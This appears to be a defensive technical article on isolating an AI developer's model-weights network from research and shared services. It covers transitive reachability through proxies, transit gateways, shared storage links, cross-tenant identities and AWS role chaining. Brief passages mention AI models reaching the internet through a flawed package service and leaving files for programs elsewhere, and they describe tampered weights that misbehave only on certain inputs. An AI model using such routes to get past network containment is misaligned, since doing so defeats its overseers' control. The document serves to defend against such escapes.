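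2. The proxy opens a new connection from 10.2.0.20 to 10.3.0.9, over the peering link between shared services and weights.
3. The proxy copies each reply back to the research machine.

The request reaches the weights machine without any packet crossing two peering links or anyone changing a route table. The weights machine's firewall allows the request because its source address is the proxy's. The flow logs in the weights network also record the proxy as the source, so an investigator needs the proxy's own log to identify the research machine that made the request.

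Many other kinds of software can do the same. Staff log in to a jump server to reach another machine. A build tool runs code that researchers submit, and that code can use any route the build machine has. Some services forward requests only because of a flaw, like the package service through which OpenAI's models reached the internet.

Engineers also build these paths on purpose. In the Google developer forum thread *Transitive routing*, a user asked about this limit of peering, and someone suggested putting a proxy in the middle network. A Microsoft tutorial uses one ordinary Ubuntu machine to route traffic between networks that have no direct link. These are reasonable ways to connect networks, but they remove a separation that another team may rely on.

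### Calculating which networks can reach which

A developer can look for such paths by treating the networks as a directed graph. Each network is a node, and an arrow from u to v means that the routes and firewall rules let a machine in u open a connection to a machine in v. Let F be the set of networks that contain a forwarding machine. Then:

u reaches v ⇔ u → v, or u → x₁ → … → xₖ → v with every xᵢ in F

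The arrows can also be written as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever there is an arrow from the row's network to the column's (R for research, S for shared services, W for weights):

```
        R  S  W
   R  [ 0  1  0 ]
   S  [ 1  0  1 ]
   W  [ 0  1  0 ]
```

With no forwarding machines, the matrix is the whole answer. Four of the six ordered pairs can connect, and research to weights isn't one of them. To add a forwarding machine in shared services, let F also stand for a matrix with a single 1, in the S row and S column. The product AFA then gives every path with one forwarding stop. For research to weights:

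(AFA)ᴿᵂ = Aᴿˢ × Fˢˢ × Aˢᵂ = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

The entry for weights to research is 1 for the same reason, so all six pairs can now connect. In a larger environment, a script would then compute AFAFA and longer products until no new pairs appeared.

The internet can be a fourth node. It has an arrow from shared services, because the package mirror downloads software, but no outgoing arrows, because the developer accepts no connections from outside.

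| From | Reaches by routing alone | Added by forwarding in shared services |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Shared services | Weights, internet |
| Shared services | Research, weights, internet | None |
| Weights | Shared services | Research, internet |
| Internet | None | None |

Routing alone connects five of the twelve ordered pairs, and forwarding raises that to nine. The arrows show which side can open a connection, but data can flow both ways once it is open. A researcher who can connect to a weights machine may be able to download data from it, and a program on a weights machine that can connect to the internet can upload data to it.

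The hard part is deciding which networks belong in F. The package mirror normally forwards requests only to package registries, but an intruder who controlled it could use it to forward other traffic. The calculation is therefore worth running twice, once with the machines that forward by design and once with every machine that could forward if an intruder controlled it. Any pair of networks that appears only in the second result is separate only as long as those machines are secure. A tool that reads only route tables and firewall rules will miss both kinds of forwarding.

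Treating a whole network as one node can also exaggerate the risk. If the weights firewall accepts connections only from one deployment machine, a proxy elsewhere in shared services can't reach weights directly. The developer then needs a graph of machines instead of networks. That graph should include the arrows inside shared services, because an intruder on the proxy may be able to move to the deployment machine.

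### The jump server at a water utility

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found a path of this kind when it tested a water utility's defences at the utility's request. The utility kept its plant equipment network separate from its office network, with a jump server connecting the two. Paganini (2026) reported in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that CISA's testers logged in to the jump server with credentials meant for a file transfer service.

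Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes* adds that the login required no second factor and that the testers then had "visibility over the OT network", meaning the plant's network. Trout sells access gateways for this situation, so it has a commercial interest in its view that the login was the main failure, but the facts it quotes from CISA support that view.

The jump server had no outbound internet access, so the testers' software on it couldn't contact them. The utility's staff also soon quarantined the machine. Both measures took effect only after the login succeeded. A jump server in the developer's shared services network would have the same place in the graph, although the utility's networks were not cloud networks.

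### Ten networks on one transit gateway

Peering becomes tedious as the number of networks grows. Linking every pair among ten networks takes 45 peerings, each with its own request, acceptance and routes. With a transit gateway, the developer attaches each network once and the gateway routes packets between them.

By default, AWS associates every attachment with a single route table in the gateway and adds every network's addresses to that table. If each network's own routes lead to the gateway and the firewalls permit the traffic, each of the ten networks can then exchange traffic with the other nine, giving 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. In the three-network example, replacing the peerings with a transit gateway on default settings would connect research to weights without a forwarding machine.

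AWS's *Transit gateway configuration* tells customers to clear both defaults when they create the gateway and to use separate route tables for different types of network. Two settings then control which networks can reach which others. Association determines which table the gateway uses for packets arriving from a network, and propagation determines which tables list that network's addresses. An attachment can have only one associated table but can propagate to several.

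Suppose four of the ten networks are for research, three are for products, two hold weights and one holds shared services. Each group gets a table that lists its own members and shared services, while the table for shared services lists all the others. The pairs that can exchange traffic are:

- within research, 4 × 3 = 12
- within products, 3 × 2 = 6
- within weights, 2 × 1 = 2
- between shared services and the nine others, 9 × 2 = 18

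The separate tables have removed 52 pairs, leaving 38. But one general-purpose proxy in shared services restores all 52, because every network can reach it and it can reach them all.

The developer gets a better result by also cutting the routes between the weights networks and shared services, and giving the weights networks their own copies of the few services their machines need.

| Gateway tables | Pairs by routing alone | Pairs with a proxy in shared services |
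|---|---|---|
| Default | 90 | 90 |
| One table per group | 38 | 90 |
| One table per group, weights cut off from shared services | 34 | 58 |

In the last row, the proxy connects the eight other networks to one another (8 × 7 = 56 pairs), and the two weights networks can reach only each other. This setup requires maintaining a second package mirror. Checkpoints can still move through the storage service, subject to the policies that protect the bucket.

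A shared internet exit can let research traffic reach product networks even without a proxy. In AWS's example of a central exit, the gateway has a default route, which sends traffic that matches no more specific route to a single exit network. There, a NAT gateway, which lets many machines share one outside address, passes the traffic to the internet. If the research table contains such a default route, a packet addressed to a product network matches no other route and goes to the exit network. If the exit also serves products, it has a route back to them for replies, and the NAT gateway can send the research packet along that route. A blackhole route, which drops packets for a given range of addresses, prevents this, but AWS presents it as optional.

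Attaching only a small, empty subnet doesn't limit exposure much, because traffic can then reach every subnet in the same availability zone.

Companies also join networks for good reasons. *Zero-Downtime AWS Transit Gateway Hub-Spoke Migration*, an engineer's account, describes a company with three separate gateways, for development, pre-production and production. The security team needed a vulnerability scanner in one environment to reach services in another, so the company redesigned the whole platform around a central hub with a firewall. A firewall that inspects all the traffic is a real control, but the environments previously had no path between them, and their separation now depends on the firewall's rules.

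A team that moves large datasets may keep a peering link alongside its transit gateway to save money. Data that crosses a peering link within one availability zone is free, according to AWS's *VPC peering*, while a transit gateway charges by the gigabyte. The gateway's route tables don't show the link, and its flow logs don't record the link's traffic, as Cloud Security Alliance's *How Can Transit Gateway VPC Flow Logs Help My Incident & Response Readiness?* points out. A reachability calculation based only on the gateway will therefore miss any path that uses the link.

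### Several accounts in one network

A developer can also let several accounts put their machines in the same virtual network, called a shared VPC. This is useful for training because the fastest traffic between accelerators can't leave a virtual network. Each team keeps its own account and permissions, while one central account manages the network.

Every machine in a shared VPC has a route to every other, since the route table always includes the network's own addresses. If research, shared services and weights were three accounts in one network, each could connect to the other two unless a firewall rule stopped it. AWS's *VPC sharing* recommends this arrangement when the network's owner doesn't have to strictly control how teams are isolated, so it suits research and weights poorly.

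According to AWS's *Responsibilities and permissions for owners and participants*, the account that owns the network manages the subnets, route tables, subnet access lists, peering links and gateway attachments, while participating accounts manage their own machines and the security groups (firewall rules) around them. An administrator of the weights account could therefore allow traffic from research machines by editing one security group, without asking the network's owner. The owner could block the traffic with a subnet access list, but only if the two teams use different subnets, because those lists don't apply to traffic within a subnet.

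Google Cloud centralises more of this control. The firewall rules belong to the project that owns the shared network, and people in other projects can't edit them without permission in that project. But a rule can apply to any machine with a certain network tag, and people who manage the machines can often change the tags. A researcher could then bring a machine under a permissive rule written for another purpose. Google's secure tags are a safer basis for such rules because they have their own access controls.

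### Private service links

Research and weights needed only the package mirror, but peering gave them a two-way connection to the whole shared services network. A private service link connects them only to the mirror. The shared services account publishes the mirror as a service, and the other accounts each create a private endpoint for it in their own networks, much like the endpoints for storage. Machines in research can open connections to the mirror through the endpoint, but the mirror can't open connections back.

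The graph now has two arrows, from research to shared services and from weights to shared services. No arrow runs from shared services to either network, so an intruder who takes over the mirror still can't connect to the weights network.

| Arrangement of the three networks | Pairs by routing alone | Pairs with forwarding in shared services |
|---|---|---|
| Two peerings | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Transit gateway with default tables | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
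| Shared VPC, before firewall rules | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Two private links to the mirror | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The endpoint doesn't act as a router either. *Preventing accidental internet exposure of AWS resources* (2023) explains that AWS checks the destination of traffic sent to an endpoint's network interface and drops packets bound for the internet.

Private links still leave several risks. If the mirror can reach the internet and has a flaw that makes it forward requests, both research and weights can get out through it. A program in one network can also leave a file on the mirror for a program in the other to collect, as happened at OpenAI. An intruder who controls the mirror can answer a request for software with a malicious package, which the weights machine will install.

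### Google Cloud and Azure

| Type of link | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two networks | VPC peering | VPC Network Peering | Virtual network peering |
| Central router | Transit gateway | Network Connectivity Center hub | Virtual WAN hub |
| To one service | PrivateLink | Private Service Connect | Private Link |

Peering isn't transitive on any of the three, but other details differ. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Network Peering*, peered networks on Google Cloud automatically exchange routes to their ordinary private subnets, and customers can't turn this off or choose which subnets to share. So the firewall is the only control over which parts of a network its peer can reach. It blocks inbound connections by default, but many companies already have a rule that admits all private addresses, which immediately lets in a new peer.

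Google Cloud can also pass on other routes, including one to a load balancer with forwarding machines behind it. The community article *Using network appliances to overcome the transitive VPC peering routing* proposes using virtual machines to forward traffic across two peering links.

On Azure, the default firewall rules accept traffic from peered networks, so a new peering is open in both directions until someone restricts it. Microsoft tells customers who want transitive connections to put a gateway or a forwarding appliance in the central network. Azure can also create peerings in bulk. An administrator puts networks in a group, and Azure's network manager links every member directly to all the others, so a group of ten networks again has all 90 pairs connected. Microsoft promotes this as managing one group instead of more than a hundred separate peerings, but anyone who can add a network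 to the group can connect it to every other member.

### Links to other clouds and GPU providers

Some developers keep their data with one cloud provider and rent accelerators from another, or from a specialist company. A VPN or a leased private circuit usually joins the two sides, and routers at each end exchange lists of the addresses they can reach.

On AWS, research can't use a VPN that belongs to shared services through a peering connection. Google Cloud allows this if shared services exports its custom routes and research imports them. Research can then send packets to the GPU provider through the VPN, but the router in shared services must also advertise the research addresses to the provider so that replies can return. The export covers all such routes, so if shared services had a second VPN to an office, research would receive a route to the office too. Azure has an equivalent pair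 of settings, which Microsoft's *Create a transit VNet using VNet peering* calls "Allow gateway transit" and "Use remote gateways".

A transit gateway needs more care, because with the default route tables a VPN attached to it can reach every other attached network. Even in AWS's example of isolated networks, each network can exchange traffic with the VPN. A proxy at the far end of the VPN could therefore connect networks that the gateway keeps apart, and the developer can't rule this out because it can't inspect the GPU provider's route tables.

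AWS customers also can't filter the routes that an attachment propagates. The gateway prefers the most specific route, so if the provider's router advertised 10.3.7.0/24 by mistake, traffic for that part of the weights network would leave through the VPN. The developer can avoid this by turning off propagation for the VPN and entering its few legitimate routes by hand. The developer can also connect the VPN to a small separate network and put a firewall between that network and the rest.

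The alternative is to omit the network link and let the rented cluster read and write files through the storage service. The bucket's network condition then needs an exception for the GPU provider's addresses, so there is one rule to monitor instead of a set of routes.

### Overlapping addresses

AWS doesn't let customers peer two networks whose address ranges overlap, even to connect only the parts that don't overlap. Google Cloud doesn't either, and it also checks for overlaps among the subnets of all networks peered with the same network.

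A developer could use this by giving research and weights the same range, so that nobody can peer them by accident. This takes little effort, but it doesn't affect a proxy, which has its own address on each connection, or a private service link. Overlap may even encourage forwarding, because an engineer who inherits two networks with clashing addresses, perhaps after a merger, can put a proxy between them in an afternoon instead of renumbering hundreds of machines. Identical addresses also make logs harder to read after an intrusion.

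### Who approves a new link

A peering on AWS needs the agreement of both networks' owners, and a request expires if nobody accepts it within seven days. In a shared VPC, only the account that owns the network can create or accept a peering. The owner of a transit gateway decides which attachments to accept. A setting can make the gateway accept attachments from other accounts automatically, and *Ensure 'Auto accept shared attachments' is disabled*, a guide from the security vendor Spectral, advises customers to turn it off. AWS does not ask the owner of the weights network to approve new attachments to the gateway, although a newly attached network may be able to reach the weights if it uses the same route table, so the developer has to require that owner's approval in its own procedures.

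A service control policy can reserve the decision for a central network team:

```
{
  "Sid": "OnlyNetworkTeamMakesLinks",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "ec2:CreateVpcPeeringConnection",
    "ec2:AcceptVpcPeeringConnection",
    "ec2:CreateTransitGatewayVpcAttachment",
    "ec2:CreateTransitGatewayPeeringAttachment",
    "ec2:AcceptTransitGatewayPeeringAttachment",
    "ec2:CreateVpnConnection"
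  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/network-admin"
    }
  }
}
```

Google Cloud has an organization policy constraint that limits which networks a project may peer with, and a customer can write an Azure Policy that denies peerings outside an approved list.

The approval step has failed once. *AWS Transit Gateway Peering Exploit* (Sheard, 2024) described a flaw that let an account request a link between two transit gateways in different regions and then approve its own request. Sheard's company, DoiT, reported the flaw on July 25, 2024, and AWS had fixed it by August 7. Sheard wrote that anyone could have gained access to a customer's network this way. That may overstate the danger, because links between gateways use only routes that administrators enter by hand. Without such a route, the network's replies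 would probably not have reached the attacker.

Sheard recommended an SCP that blocks accepting such links. This is useful for the developer's own accounts, but an SCP does not affect requests from outsiders, so only AWS could fix the problem.

No organization policy blocks an engineer from installing a proxy on an existing machine, because the installation creates no peering, attachment or route and sends the control plane no request that AWS could refuse. The owner of the weights network therefore needs a say in what software runs on any machine that can connect to it, and the reachability calculation must be repeated when that software changes as well as when the routes change.

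## Microsoft's AI research storage link, 2020 to 2023

Environments with no network path between them can still exchange files through shared storage, and a single link can open that storage to the internet. Microsoft's AI researchers published such a link in July 2020 so that anyone could download their open image-recognition models. When the security company Wiz found it in June 2023, the link gave access to an entire Azure storage account, including about 38 terabytes of private files.

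### What the link opened

Wiz found "robust-models-transfer", a Microsoft project on the code-hosting site GitHub, while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. The project's instructions gave an Azure address for downloading the models. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, that address gave access to every container (Azure's term for a bucket) in the storage account. Private files in the account included backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

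The link also granted full control, so anyone who had it could overwrite or delete the files.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2020 | The researchers publish the link, which expires on October 5, 2021 |
| October 6, 2021 | They extend the expiry date to October 6, 2051 |
| June 22, 2023 | Wiz reports the link to Microsoft |
| June 24, 2023 | Microsoft revokes it |
| July 7, 2023 | Microsoft replaces it on GitHub |
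| September 18, 2023 | The incident becomes public |

If the original link was as broad as the one Wiz found, the storage account was open for almost three years.

Microsoft (2023) concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It did not explain why the passwords in the backups were harmless, although they may have stopped working when the two employees left the company. It also did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link.

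Microsoft found no flaw in Azure Storage. The mistake was in how Microsoft, as a customer of its own cloud, had used the service. One of its scanners had detected the link on GitHub, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

### A link that carries its own permissions

Microsoft calls this kind of link a shared access signature, or SAS. It consists of a storage address followed by a list of fields. For a link that lets someone read one file for one hour, the main fields might be:

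```
sp=r
st=2026-12-01T09:00:00Z
se=2026-12-01T10:00:00Z
sr=b
sig=(signature)
```

The first field gives the permissions, here only reading. The next two give the start and expiry times, and `sr=b` limits the link to a single file. The creator calculates the signature from the other fields and a secret key:

sig = HMAC-SHA256(key, permissions + start + expiry + resource + …)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can work out without the key. When a request arrives, Azure repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If someone has changed `sp=r` to `sp=rw` to add write access, the codes no longer match and Azure refuses the request. If they match, Azure needs nothing else to authorize the request, as Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains, so anyone who has the link can use it without signing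 in.

Microsoft's researchers used an account SAS, which can cover a whole storage account. Its creator signs it with the account key, a secret that gives access to all the data in the account. The signing happens on the creator's own computer, so Azure has no record of the link. Administrators can't list existing links, and the storage account still looks private in its settings.

Auditing their use is also difficult. An administrator can turn on logging for each storage account, at extra cost, but the logs record a link only when someone uses it. The logs also don't distinguish one kind of SAS from another, according to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*.

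To revoke an account SAS, the administrator must replace the key that signed it. This cancels every other link signed with the same key, and any program that uses the key stops working until someone gives it the new one. An administrator who doesn't know which programs use the key has a reason to delay replacing it. Wiz adds that intruders have created such links to keep their access to storage, so replacing the keys should be part of cleaning up after an intrusion.

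Azure has two other kinds of signed link:

| Kind of link | Signed with | Widest reach | Longest life | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | Account key | Whole storage account | No fixed limit | Replace the account key |
| Service SAS | Account key | One container of files | No fixed limit | Replace the account key, or change a stored access policy |
| User delegation SAS | Temporary key tied to an Entra identity | One container of files | Seven days | Revoke the temporary key, or remove the signer's permissions |

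A stored access policy is a rule that Azure keeps with the container. If the creator of a service SAS ties it to such a policy, an administrator can later cancel the link by changing the policy, without replacing the account key.

For a user delegation SAS, the creator first signs in and requests a temporary key. Each link then carries the creator's identity, and Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* defines what it allows as an intersection:

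allowed = signer's own permissions ∩ permissions written in the link

A researcher who can only read a container therefore can't create a link that writes to it. Azure still doesn't list the individual links, and revoking the temporary key cancels all the links that depend on it. Revocation may also be delayed because Azure caches both the key and the signer's permissions. But a forgotten link stops working within a week.

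### Which boundary would have helped

**Separate storage accounts.** A SAS can grant access to only one storage account. If the researchers had kept the open models in a separate account, the same link would have exposed only files that Microsoft was giving away. A separate container in the same account would not have been enough, because the link covered every container. Wiz also recommends a dedicated storage account for external sharing. This boundary is the best of the four because it would have worked even though the link was too broad, was valid for decades and went unnoticed. It would not have stopped strangers from replacing the public models.

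Model weights are safer still in a separate subscription. Azure's roles for managing storage accounts let their holders read the account keys, which give access to everything in the account, even though the roles don't grant direct access to the files. An administrator with such a role across a subscription can therefore open every storage account in it.

A customer can disable a storage account's keys, which makes the account reject every request that depends on them, including requests through existing links. Microsoft made this setting generally available on May 7, 2021, after the researchers had created the original link but five months before they renewed it. With the keys disabled, the renewed link, which ran until 2051, would never have worked. The researchers could have used a user delegation SAS, which Microsoft had offered in preview since September 2019, but they would have had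 to replace it on GitHub every week, so they would probably have looked for another way to publish the models.

Azure accepts account keys unless the customer turns them off, and some Azure services depend on them. Cloud Shell, for example, can't access its saved files without them. Microsoft advises customers to move programs to Entra sign-in before turning the keys off.

The day after the original link expired, the researchers extended it by thirty years. A limit on link lifetimes would have helped only if Azure had enforced it. According to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, customers can now set a maximum lifetime for links to a storage account. By default, Azure only logs links that exceed the maximum, but a stricter setting blocks them. Microsoft still described the maximum as "recommended" in 2024, so such a policy probably could not have blocked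 the link in 2021.

Even a short-lived link exposes the files while it lasts. Copying all 38 terabytes at 1 gigabit per second takes about three and a half days, but a thief could have copied just the passwords in much less time.

According to Microsoft's *Describe Azure Storage network security controls*, Azure checks the network a request comes from before checking any credential, so a signed link can't override a network rule. Microsoft had previewed these rules in 2017. If the storage account had accepted requests only from company networks, Wiz could not have opened the private files. But the public could not have downloaded the models either, and the researchers would have had to remove the restriction or move the models elsewhere. Network rules therefore suit the private storage account once the public files are in a separate account.

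A separate encryption key would not have helped, because Azure's storage service decrypts files for any caller it admits.

### A bucket that research and production share

Most developers don't publish a link to their private storage, but many keep models in a bucket that both research and production can reach. If researchers save finished models there and production machines load them to serve customers, the bucket connects the two environments even when they have separate accounts and no peering link.

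A bucket policy names principals from both accounts in one document, so a research administrator who can edit it can also decide who reads production's files. On AWS, each edit replaces the whole policy, so someone adding a research role can accidentally delete a restriction that production relies on. Grants can also be wider than intended. A research role with write access to every file in the bucket, instead of one folder, can change production's files too. An RCP that admits everyone in the organization doesn't help, because both accounts belong to it.

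In 2024, researchers found 346,381 files belonging to WotNot, a customer-service chatbot provider, in an open Google Cloud bucket (Malwarebytes, *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*, 2024). WotNot had changed the bucket's policies for one particular use.

S3 has an older system of access lists that can grant access to a bucket or a single file separately from the bucket policy, so a reviewer who reads only the policy will miss those grants. AWS now turns these lists off for new buckets, but older buckets may still use them.

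Azure storage accounts also have a list of the networks that may connect. Microsoft allows up to 400 virtual network rules for each storage account, and the networks can belong to any subscription in any Entra tenant. If the research and production networks are both on the list, the two environments can pass files to each other through the account as long as their permissions allow it.

Permissions to write determine which way data can move. Let W(A) be the set of files that environment A can write and R(B) the set that environment B can read. Then:

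A can send data to B ⇔ W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅

A single shared file is enough.

| Research can | Production can | Data can move |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Read | From research to production |
| Read | Write | From production to research |
| Read and write | Read and write | Both ways |

Anyone with Microsoft's link could read and write to the whole storage account. They could therefore copy out Microsoft's data and alter models that other people might download.

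### When the other side loads the file

The models on Microsoft's GitHub page were in a format based on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions, so loading the file can run a program on the user's machine. Wiz warned that an attacker could have hidden malicious code in every model in the storage account, and that the project's users would then have run it. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported that an attacker had done this.

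The same thing can happen in a shared bucket. If a thief uses a researcher's stolen login to add code to a model file, and production loads that file with pickle, the code runs on a production machine under that machine's role. It can then read whatever the role can read, perhaps including customer data. This works even if production accepts no network connections from research, because the production machine fetches the file itself.

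Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, avoid this danger. But an attacker who can replace the file can still change the weights, so production would serve a model that behaves differently from the one the developer tested. The altered model may pass ordinary checks and misbehave only on certain inputs.

Software downloads carry the same risk. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro described other Microsoft links that granted too much access. The links included write permission, which could have let an attacker replace software that Microsoft had released.

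A safer arrangement uses two buckets. Researchers write to the first, and a release program checks each model and copies it to the second, which production can read but not change. The release program records a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, in a place where researchers can't write. Production recalculates the hash before loading the model and rejects the file if it has changed. The copying delays each release and uses more storage, and the release program becomes a target. It should therefore check models without loading them through pickle, or load them only on an isolated machine.

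### Exposed AI storage in 2026

In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported finding 17.6 million files in a publicly accessible Azure storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to models from several developers. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) puts the total at 22.72 terabytes, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Some of the logs contained users' home addresses and dates of birth, and others came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The bucket also held documents about research on developing language models.

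Images, video and audio took up about 98 percent of the space, so the chat logs were a tiny part of the total. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied the files, and they thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not determine its cause.

Another case from 2026 involved a storage system that required users to sign in. The app Chat & Ask AI kept its data in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a misconfiguration let almost anyone become an "authenticated" user and access that data. An independent researcher found 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

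Bucket permissions can contain the same mistake. On Google Cloud, `allAuthenticatedUsers` includes anyone with a Google account, and the similarly named group in S3's access lists includes every AWS customer. A developer can test for this by requesting a harmless file from outside the company, once without signing in and once from a new account with no connection to the company.

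## Microsoft's test tenant, 2023 to 2024: trusted identities between environments

When one environment accepts another's identities, an intruder can cross between them even if they share no network or storage. In late November 2023, a group that the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into an old Microsoft test tenant. An application there had access to Microsoft's corporate tenant, and the group used that application to read senior executives' email.

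### One application, two tenants

Practical 365's *Practical Protection Azure AD Apps and Tenancy* explains that users in one tenant (an identity directory) can't see another tenant's data unless administrators take special action. It adds that many administrators don't think about how applications get access.

An application in Entra has its own identity. Its developer registers it in one tenant, called the home tenant, and usually manages its credentials there. When an administrator of a second tenant accepts the application, Entra creates an entry for it in that tenant and records what it may do there. Anyone who controls the application in its home tenant can then use every permission the second tenant has granted it.

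The home tenant was for testing, and the second was the corporate tenant that holds employees' email. The intruders guessed the password of a test user whose login required no second factor, then took control of what Microsoft describes as a legacy test application with "elevated access" to the corporate environment. Microsoft has not published the application's exact permissions, but they evidently included the power to grant further permissions, because the intruders used the application to give themselves access to mailboxes. In *Hunting M365 Invaders*, the security vendor Splunk considers it likely that the application's permissions predated the attack.

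Microsoft points out that its current rules would require a second factor on such a login. That would have blocked this attack, but a dishonest tester or someone with a leaked application key would still have had the same permissions. The more important missing boundary was in the corporate tenant, where nobody had withdrawn the application's access.

### What the group read

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. It removed the group's access to the mailboxes on or about January 13, according to Microsoft's *Item 1.05. Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, a filing with the US securities regulator. The group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, had entered a very small percentage of employees' email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and taken some messages and attachments. Microsoft (2024)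 reported on January 19 that the group was initially looking for information about itself, and that there was no evidence yet that it had reached production systems, source code or AI systems.

Microsoft (2024) reported that by March 8 it had evidence that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into other systems, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft also had to warn customers who had sent it passwords or other secrets by email. It still had no evidence that anyone had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts. The update did not mention AI systems.

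Investigators found the intrusion in audit logs and in records of Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read mailboxes. The group had sent its traffic through a large, changing set of household internet addresses, so a list of known hostile addresses would have helped little. Microsoft instead suggests alerts such as one for an application that starts reading far more email than before.

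### Removing millions of tenants

Microsoft's *Security above all else* (May 2024) committed the company to removing all unused and outdated systems from its tenants and to closing every path by which an intruder could use an identity to move between tenants, environments or clouds.

By September 2024, Microsoft had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report*. The tenant total reached 6.3 million in its April 2025 update. In November 2025, *Secure Future Initiative What's New* added another 560,000 tenants and 83,000 applications.

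A company can easily accumulate tenants. According to Microsoft's *Zero Trust protect tenants*, any user can create one unless the company restricts this, and the creator by default becomes its Global Administrator, the most powerful role. Microsoft built a system that gives its employees' new test tenants secure settings and a limited lifetime. It also set up a separate group of tenants, with strict access controls, for testing, demonstrations and work with partners.

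Deleting unused tenants and applications doesn't remove links that are still in use. For those, Microsoft has been confining each application's credentials to one tenant or security boundary, so that an intruder who steals them can't use them to enter another. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that this work was 98.7 percent complete in July 2026 and that 1.4 million unused applications had been removed. The intruders of 2023 needed only one application, so even a small remainder matters, but its size is hard to judge from a percentage without the total number of credentials. If the total were 100,000, 1,300 credentials would still cross a boundary.

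### Trust policies on AWS

On AWS, the equivalent link is a role that principals in another account can assume. The worked design for a weights account avoided such roles, but a developer might prefer them because they shorten the bucket policy. The weights account would then contain a role called `checkpoint-reader`, and evaluators would assume that role to read released checkpoints.

The role's trust policy could admit the whole evaluation account:

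```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222233334444:root"},
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole"
}
```

The `Principal` line refers to the whole account, not just its root user, despite the word `root`. Any principal in the evaluation account can assume the role if its own permissions allow it. That account's administrators set those permissions, so they can increase the number of readers from two to two hundred without any change in the weights account.

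A narrower policy admits one role under two conditions:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222233334444:role/checkpoint-tester"
  },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-evaluation"},
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-03-31T00:00:00Z"}
  }
}
```

The request must now come from `checkpoint-tester`, through the evaluation network, before the end of March. The network condition works only if that network has a private endpoint for STS, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials. The trust expires on that date unless someone renews it. An expiry date would have helped with an application left over from old tests.

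AWS checks these conditions only when the caller assumes the role. Someone who copies the resulting credentials to another computer can use them there until they expire, so the bucket still needs its own network rule.

### When A may become B and B may become C

The evaluation account's administrators also decide who may take on `checkpoint-tester`, and each of those principals can go on to read the weights. Links like this can form a chain across several accounts:

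```
Research account      Shared services account    Weights account
role A: notebook  ->  role B: build          ->  role C: checkpoint-reader
```

Here an engineer has added the build role, B, to C's trust policy so that the build tools can test the code that loads checkpoints. B's trust policy allows A because researchers start their own builds. A researcher using A can therefore assume B, then use B's credentials to assume C, even though no single policy includes both A and C.

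Peering links don't combine this way, since AWS won't forward a packet across two of them. With roles, the caller makes a new request at each step, and AWS evaluates each request separately. The new session has only the new role's permissions. AWS limits a session obtained through another role to one hour, but the caller can repeat the request.

The number of indirect paths grows quickly. If 40 research roles may become B, and B may become any of five roles in the weights account, 45 direct links create 200 indirect ones (40 × 5).

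A developer can find these paths with the same kind of graph as for networks, with roles as the nodes. An arrow runs from one role to another if the second role's trust policy admits the first and the first has permission to make the request. Every role can forward, so:

A can become C ⇔ there is a path of arrows from A to C

The graph also needs arrows for principals that can edit B's trust policy, because they can add themselves to it, and for people who can change the code that runs as B, because they can use B's permissions without assuming the role.

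The audit log in the weights account records B as the caller when someone takes on C, so an investigator has to search the shared services account's log to find A. AWS offers a label called a source identity, which stays with the session through every later role. C's trust policy can refuse callers without one. The label is only as reliable as the system that first sets it, which should be the company's sign-in system rather than the researcher's own program.

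The developer can break the chain by making C trust only a role that AWS gives directly to the evaluation machines and that no person or other role may take on. Anyone who can run code on those machines can still use the role, but the list of who can do so is much shorter to check.

### A trusted company with many customers

Developers also let other companies into their accounts, for example to monitor what a cluster costs. The monitoring company has its own AWS account, and each customer creates a role that this account may take on. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes how one customer could use this arrangement to reach another's data:

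1. The developer creates a role for the monitoring company and gives the company the role's identifier.
2. Another customer learns or guesses that identifier, which isn't a secret, and enters it as its own.
3. The monitoring company takes on the developer's role, believing that it is working for the other customer.
4. AWS allows this because the trust policy admits the monitoring company, and the other customer receives information about the developer's account.

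The monitoring company is the deputy, a trusted party with more access than the customer who misdirects it. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* points out that a list of trusted principals often isn't enough, because a trusted principal may be acting for the wrong customer.

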